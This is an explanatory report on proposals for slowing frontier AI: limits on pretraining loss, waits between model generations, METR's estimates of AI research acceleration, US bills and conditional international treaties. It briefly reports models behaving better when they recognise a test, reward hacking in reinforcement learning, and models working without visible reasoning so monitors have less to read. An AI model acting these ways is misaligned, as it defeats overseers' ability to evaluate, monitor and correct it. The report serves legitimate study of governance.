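To calculate it, researchers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss for that token is −ln *p*, which is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as *p* gets smaller. The average over all the tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. In this invented example, two models predict the same four tokens:

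| Next token | Model A's probability | Loss | Model B's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| kettle | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| hot | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 1.15 | | 0.79 |

Model A's perplexity is *e*^1.15, or about 3.2, so its uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is about 2.2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

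Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about what the text describes. A model that gives a high probability to the next line of a proof, for example, has probably learned some mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from the simple process of learning to predict text, and that later techniques mainly make use of it. He therefore wants developers to use loss, a measure of prediction error, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

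A limit on loss can also cover models that the compute thresholds in American law miss. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate. These models, some of which advanced the frontier, would fall below the threshold in California and New York. A limit on loss would still apply when a developer finds a more efficient training method, because the same computation then produces a lower loss.

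### How a limit on loss would work

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He has not written a full procedure, but a simple version would work like this:

1. Developers agree on a text for the test, which none of them may use in training.
2. They agree on a first limit and a milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI models read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works.
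3. Each developer measures the loss during pretraining and stops before it falls below the limit.
4. Once researchers reach the milestone, the developers move to the next limit, with a new milestone.

The limit is not tied to a date. It holds until the monitoring research is finished, whether that takes three months or five years, so developers lose little time if the research is quick. Developers can also measure the model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, when the model cannot yet act as an agent.

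Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. In November, OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, and its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761.

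The time left depends on how fast the loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, it would take roughly a year and a half to reach 0.70 and two and a half years to reach 0.68. If the recent pace continued, developers who agreed on a limit of 0.70 would have until about February 2027 to choose a common test and appoint a judge.

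The common test is hard to agree on because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A's developer split the same four words into six tokens, and the model still gave the whole phrase the same probability. The total loss would still be 4.6, but the average would drop from 1.15 to 0.77. Model A would then appear slightly better than model B, even though it gave the phrase a probability of 1% and model B gave it 4%. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignores this difference would restrict Anthropic first. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

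OpenAI took its test text from its own code, which rivals cannot use and outsiders cannot inspect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, say a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text. Choosing the limit is harder. Pachocki concedes that loss is detached from the specific tests people can act on, and that nobody knows its floor, the unpredictability in text that no model can remove. The limit would rest on a forecast that new and dangerous abilities will appear only below 0.70.

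### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes shared measures, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows the figures that 机器之心 reports. The two companies used different test texts, so their losses cannot be compared.

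| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was 12 points more capable.

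The longer record supports Kaplan. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have made nearly all of its progress up to late 2025, including the move to models that reason at length. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the oldest points, but the o3 comparison does not depend on them. The relation may also be changing, since OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster in 2026.

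Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should. Companies normally want to lower it, but under a limit they would want it to stay high. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model on a different objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers never see the loss, so raising it would do the developer almost no harm. But a company that wants a low score on a broad capability index has to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors can detect a lie more easily.

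Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every token with a Z a probability of zero. Even a small distortion can raise loss considerably. If model A gave "is" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.80, its average loss would rise from 1.15 to 2.82. Auditors would notice a missing letter, and they could look for subtler tricks by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. But some cases would be ambiguous, because a company might adopt a new training objective for good reasons. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives unless a company sabotages it on purpose.

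Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder on tasks. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one awards points can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the purpose of the task. As evidence for his objection, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent models, in which those with larger pretrained models showed less misaligned behaviour. From smallest to largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better.

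This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. It covers only four models, and the one with the best score was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. There is also evidence for the opposite worry, since OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the AI models used as monitors will improve too. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody has compared the two risks directly.

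A limit on loss could still be useful despite these objections. Larsen and colleagues would welcome one even in its current form, because it would slow some progress and set a standard that developers could then improve. But they accept that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. In that case, the limit would come too late to prevent the event that most worries its supporters.

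### Several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- a broad capability index for the finished model
- tests of whether a model can evade the people or systems monitoring it
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

Embedded evaluators, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept, would check the results. They could also test unreleased models, which matter most here because companies use them in research before anyone else has access.

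These measures make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In Kaplan's table, the index would have flagged o3, while loss gives a warning before reinforcement learning begins. Developers would need a rule for combining them. If any one measure could halt work, and each of four had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the company would stop needlessly about 34% of the time. If a halt required all four alarms, needless halts would be rare, but a company could avoid a halt by manipulating only one measure. Kaplan's set is probably a better guide to danger than loss alone, though Pachocki's single number would be easier to write into an agreement and harder to argue about.

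### A wait between model generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei uses "full" to mean that an AI builds its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement or understanding.

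The speed limit is a waiting period. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Because the wait starts when a model is completed, nobody has to predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive or which loss they correspond to. Someone would still have to define "significantly greater", because a company might otherwise avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

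The choice of 60 days depends on an assumption about how quickly developers build new models. Anthropic introduced leading models in April, June, August and September 2026, about one every two months. If building each one had required the previous model's help, a 60-day wait would have roughly halved the pace. If a generation took a year to build, the same wait would add only about a sixth to that time.

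In practice the wait would have less effect, because researchers could keep using the previous model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project model's predictions for Amodei's proposal and for two steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
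|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The other voluntary step is to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks. According to Lifland, the forecasting model predicts that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though this is probably a slight underestimate. By this estimate, a much shorter wait applied to every model would postpone those capabilities more than a single long pause in training.

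A fixed wait is useful only if it also gives evaluators enough time to finish their tests. METR recently took 11 weeks to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is longer than the shorter wait Amodei suggests and most of the longer one. Evaluators who already worked inside the company would not have to start from scratch.

### How hard it is to measure the speed

METR's study is the most detailed attempt so far to measure the speed that such a wait is meant to control. The team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

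Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but its figure of 80% for AI's share was a guess. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

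A simple calculation shows what this uncertainty means for a waiting period. Suppose lawmakers want to return a company to its old speed, each generation brings the same improvement, and research stops during the wait. If the company now takes *g* days per generation and has become *s* times as fast, each cycle has to last *s* × *g* days again, so the wait must be

(*s* − 1) × *g* days.

With a 60-day generation, METR's different estimates imply very different waits:

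| Estimate | Speed-up | Wait needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 6 days |
| Including models from other laboratories | 1.4 | 24 days |
| Main estimate | 2 | 60 days |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 114 days |

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would suit a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times. Since research would not really stop during the waits, they would have to be longer than the table suggests. The speed-up also depends on how progress is measured. The loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster than before, but their score on the capability index has not accelerated nearly as much, so a law limiting the speed of progress would have to specify the measure.

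People also disagree about the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that nobody attributed this to AI doing the research. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, so it may have made the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the pace may now stay steady, and a fixed wait would keep its effect. If METR is right that AI is the main cause, the pace may keep increasing, and the agency would have to revise the wait repeatedly. METR's staff saw far more of the evidence than nostalgebraist did, but they too expressed considerable uncertainty.

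Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, and Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's loss for a similar reason. But it means a safety-minded company may have the most reason to keep secret the best evidence for a speed limit.

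Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's threshold of a doubling in pace plausibly due to AI. Writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the same evidence as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold required a halt, whether Anthropic had to stop work could depend on whose assessment was used.

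### Too little, too convenient or too private

The AI Futures Project thinks the proposals are far too modest. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed, companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind China.

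Much of this disagreement depends on how long researchers need to learn to control AI more capable than people. The United States might manage a slowdown alone if an extra year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, but if researchers need ten years, a slowdown by American companies alone would mostly let others catch up. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. A wait of 60 or 90 days would be long enough only if the time needed is near the low end or the agency extends the wait.

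The AI Futures Project also warns of an overhang, progress that companies have made but are not yet using. A limit on loss does not stop them from discovering better training methods. If OpenAI's methods kept improving at the 2026 rate during a one-year halt, the company could afterwards lower its loss very quickly by about 0.16, nearly the whole gap between GPT-4o and its best model in November. Someone could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and leap ahead. Larsen and colleagues still think the benefits of the time gained could outweigh the drawbacks of the later jump. They would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would also slow the discoveries, although companies could later switch that computing power back.

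David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, objects on different grounds. He accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company uses fear to obtain rules that suit it and burden its smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges the accusation in the September essay. A limit on loss would serve this purpose poorly, since it would stop the leading companies first and let others catch up. The accusation is more plausible for mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, because a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up. Companies might also agree on a limit just beyond their own best models, so that the safety standard protects their lead. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by exempting developers that are well behind the frontier and by having someone other than the leading companies set the limit.

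Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to companies setting their own pace. He argues that a decision that affects everyone should not rest with the few executives who profit from it, however sincere they are. The published proposals partly support his criticism. Pachocki names no one to judge whether developers have reached a milestone, and Anthropic decided what the public could read of METR's assessment. But the employees' petition was addressed to the government, and Amodei wants a law that lets officials block internal training as well as releases. Karpf's objection therefore applies most strongly to the voluntary measures, and companies would lose much of their control over the pace if Congress passed such a law.

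### Bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main feature | Explicit limit on the growth of capability |
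|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Yes, the government could require one |

Blocking a dangerous model also limits capability, but only one model at a time. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. Officials would then face the same problem as METR in measuring that growth, though perhaps with better access to company data. A requirement for approval before release is easier to apply, but on its own it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which Amodei's wait is meant to slow.

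The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028. If Anthropic kept up its 2026 pace, it would have introduced about nine more leading models by then.

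## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

An American law cannot slow a Chinese company, and governments are reluctant to restrain their own companies while foreign rivals carry on. Several groups have therefore drafted international agreements, some of which would stop the most advanced work at once. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, instead proposed a conditional treaty in TIME shortly after the 2024 American election. States, including at least the United States and China, would sign now and promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control.

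The article offers the treaty as a compromise between two views of the timeline. Activists wanted a worldwide pause, which many people found politically unacceptable because dangerous AI might be a long way off. But a single invention could bring it within reach in months, and the article cites the transformer, the 2017 design that helped make today's language models possible. A treaty signed in advance would cover both cases. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed other proposals and turned the idea into a list of provisions.

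### Duties now, a halt later

Most of the decisions would fall to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries. Many duties would begin as soon as the treaty took effect:

- The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time.
- Public testers examine every model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
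- Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, its procedures and its staff's attitudes to safety.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation they use.
- States track sales of AI chips, search for undeclared data centres and accept inspections.

Only the halt is conditional. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the state concerned must make sure its development stops. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models. They also reject the exemption that several other proposals give to an international laboratory.

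The provisions do not settle what happens when the institutes cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, but they call for a pause when the institutes determine that it does. An uncertain result therefore fails the first standard without triggering the second. This may well be the usual case, since Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Development might have to halt on the day the treaty takes effect if doubt is enough to stop it, or might never halt if states must first have proof of danger.

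States could narrow the gap by agreeing in advance on what would convince them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to start from an experiment that would persuade policymakers and the public, then work backwards to a practical test. The experiment could be, for example, a randomised trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

### A risk limit from nuclear power

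The TIME article proposes letting a developer continue if it can show that its model's risk of loss of control is below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article describes as the limit society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues instead cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. This equals 0.01% a year, five times the article's figure.

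A larger problem is that damage to a reactor core may kill nobody, whereas the article is about human extinction. If a loss of control killed all eight billion people, a risk of 0.002% a year would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year. The limit also applies to each model separately, so fifty models just below it could together pose a risk of about 0.1% a year if their risks were independent.

No one can measure a risk this small either. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable record. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 0.002% a year, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control, summed across all copies of the model. The figure would therefore have to come from a safety case. Scholefield and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on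 tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and later ones perhaps on mathematical proofs. The first kind of argument no longer works once a model has the capability, which is when the treaty needs a good safety case.

### Would sceptics sign?

Governments with opposite views on AI timelines can sign the same treaty, which is also the main attraction of if-then commitments. Suppose the permanent duties impose a burden of 1 unit on a state and a halt adds 100. A government that sees a 2% chance of a halt expects a burden of 3. A government that sees a 60% chance expects 61, but it presumably also thinks a halt would prevent something much worse. An agreement to stop at once would impose a burden of about 100 on both, and the first would refuse to sign.

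But the 2% is a forecast of what both AI and the institutes will do. A government that considers AI harmless and the institutes alarmist might put the chance of a halt at 50% and expect to lose 51. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) sees a similar difficulty with any treaty that relies on a council of experts. States may see the council's verdicts as a threat to their sovereignty if they are more or less cautious than the council, or if they weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently.

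The treaty also becomes harder to join as the danger approaches. In 2024 the article said that all existing AI was far below the dangerous level and that the treaty would not affect it. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had reached the company's own Critical level for hacking. A government that signed in 2027 might face a halt almost immediately, so a sceptical government would have less reason to sign than it had in 2024.

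A sceptic will also ask how a halt would end. Finke surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Criteria for AI would have to be accurate and easy to verify, even though companies would work hard to satisfy their wording regardless of their purpose. Finke recommends that a cap on training computation last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If capability doubled every four months, a state that resumed work when its notice expired could be one doubling ahead four months later.

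### Inspectors before the alarm

A state will not stop unless it can see that its rivals have stopped too, so inspectors must be working before the trigger. Scholefield and colleagues think customs and financial records are the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, features built into the chips. Chips that report their location or workload need more research, and owners might have to modify or replace existing chips. If governments left this work until the institutes raised the alarm, the halt would have to wait until it was finished or rely on trust.

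Large data centres are relatively easy to find because they use so much electricity. One of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about as much as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town, according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Scher also estimates that about three factories make the processors for nearly all AI chips. Small data centres are much harder to find, and a ban on AI research would be harder still to verify.

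Even with good inspectors, the leading state would have a motive to dispute whether the trigger had been met. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A halt would prevent the United States from extending that lead, so it would have a reason to call ambiguous evidence inconclusive, while China would have a reason to call it alarming. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. The best evidence about an American model would then come from an American agency, and other states would have to trust its results.

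Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to destroy a rival state. They give two reasons why others might not believe it. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far stronger, and leaders or their intentions may change as domination becomes possible. Both reasons also apply to a promise to halt, because the leading state would have to keep it when it may have the most to gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure that AI will bring such dominance, since partial reassurance may then be enough. This is a reason to make the promise early, while rivals are still unsure.

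The halt must also take effect before capability grows much further. Suppose the tests take 11 weeks, as METR's study of Anthropic did, governments then spend eight weeks arguing, and stopping the work everywhere takes another five. If capability doubles every four months, it will grow 2.6-fold in those 24 weeks. If the treaty instead required work to stop while the institutes tested and the governments argued, capability would grow only during the five weeks it takes to stop, by about 22%. This rule would also remove much of the advantage of prolonging a dispute, but it would cause more false alarms, the drawback a sceptical government fears most.

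### Stopping at once

Scher and other staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which states would stop advancing AI because they do not know when further progress would produce superintelligence. Scher compares the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

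| | Conditional treaty | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | May continue unless the institutes find the risk unacceptable | None above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP |
| Research on AI methods | No general restriction | No research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Chips | Tracking and inspections | Monitored facilities for any group larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s |
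| Who governs | AI safety institutes and the member states | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| If states cannot agree on the danger | Development may continue | Development stays frozen |

Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another. Chips will also spread, and states may build secret facilities. By one estimate, training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the smallest group of chips that inspectors must find shrinks to about a twenty-seventh of its original size after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone may have cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

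The argument about fog is incomplete, because whether a driver should brake hard depends on how near the cliff might be and what is lost by stopping. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no society would accept such a risk elsewhere. This reply doesn't depend on choosing a date, but it does depend on the probability of catastrophe, so a government that put that probability at one in a million could accept the logic and still refuse to sign.

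The draft's effectiveness also depends on how soon states adopt it. Scher and colleagues judged that it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it in November 2025, but warned that progress could make it less effective. By their estimate of yearly efficiency gains, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in December 2026 can achieve what took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when they wrote. That is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP they attribute to DeepSeek's R1, then a near-frontier model.

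Scher and colleagues concede that no political will exists for the full agreement and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between states. The conditional treaty's permanent duties would serve much the same purpose. Supporters of either plan could therefore start by tracking chips and training inspectors together, and leave their disagreement about the default for later.

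### Cooperating against an unknown threshold

A conditional treaty asks states to cooperate against a danger without knowing where it starts. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how well people do this, using 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, divided into 40 groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They bought their chips, and then a computerised wheel set any value that was still unknown.

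| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200 chips, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200 chips, loss of €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

If the threshold is known to be 150, a student who expects the other nine to buy 15 chips each can complete the total for €6 and avoid a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Including the ordinary return of €0.05, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. A student who pays €1 for it therefore loses money, even though the group gains.

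The same arithmetic gives how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, an extra chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers its €1 price only if *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 98% with a known threshold to 18% with the widest range.

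In the 2012 experiment, every group succeeded when only the size of the loss was uncertain. This contradicts Mengesha, who applies this research to AI and writes that cooperation also collapses when people are unsure of the consequences. The result is encouraging for a treaty, because governments may not have to agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be. They do have to agree fairly closely on where it begins. Experts might currently differ on that by a factor of ten, while the students failed to cooperate when the range was only 140 to 160.

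The experiment's numbers don't transfer to states. In the model, the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss, so if each student had stood to lose €150, cooperation could have survived a range of about 158 chips. A government that believed its country's survival was at stake might therefore cooperate despite wide uncertainty. States can also watch and punish each other over many years, while the students made one binding choice without seeing what the others did. But a state that kept developing AI might hope to dominate the others, which no student could do by buying fewer chips.

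The conditional treaty tries to avoid the problem by replacing the unknown natural threshold with a known legal one, the institutes' verdict. But crossing a legal line does no harm by itself, so other states have to attach a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions, which helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer. Scholefield and colleagues also consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives. The verdict must also come in time, and according to the 2014 paper, early signs of a tipping point can be false, missing or too late to act on. Vague warnings may still help somewhat. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none.

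### The escalator clause of 1936

Diplomats have previously written treaty limits that change if a specified event occurs. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the talks, so the negotiators added what became known as escalator clauses. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. If a country outside the treaty built larger ships, the signatories could also exceed the limits after notifying and consulting one another.

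Both provisions took effect. Japan refused the gun limit, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships because waiting for Japan's answer would have delayed them. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to assure them that it was keeping to the limits and said they would otherwise assume it was not. Japan refused, and by the end of June the three had agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

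The three governments could not inspect Japanese shipyards, so they treated a refusal to answer as the trigger. Signatories of an AI treaty could likewise treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a failed test, which would make secrecy less useful to the leading state. The three governments' response is a poorer model for speed, since almost five months passed between the request and the new limit.

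The precedent is also weaker than it looks because the escalator clause loosened a limit. It let each navy build what it already wanted, whereas a conditional AI treaty would make the leading state give something up. The Montreal Protocol is closer in this respect, since its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers. But they decide case by case and are not obliged to act on any measurement.

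### What governments have agreed

None of the main international agreements or proposals of 2026 contains a capability trigger. In September, Axios reported that the United States and China would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks recorded this.

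The incident channel is triggered by an event, so it will be useful whether AI causes trouble in 2027 or 2040. As far as either government has disclosed, it does not oblige either side to stop anything. The two governments could make it more useful by counting a failed safety test as an incident, which would warn both before any harm occurred.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The principle of human control applies at all times and needs no forecast, but it does not specify which test result should make a government stop. The first legally binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe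 adopted in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not specify one either.

A conditional treaty needs disclosure and independent checks, among other things, before its trigger is reached, so the compact could help prepare for one even without a promise to halt. But the compact may not be ready in time. If Britain needed its whole presidency to negotiate it, states would adopt it at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may already have surpassed top experts at virtually all tasks by then.

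## The probabilities inside a robust choice: an example worked by hand

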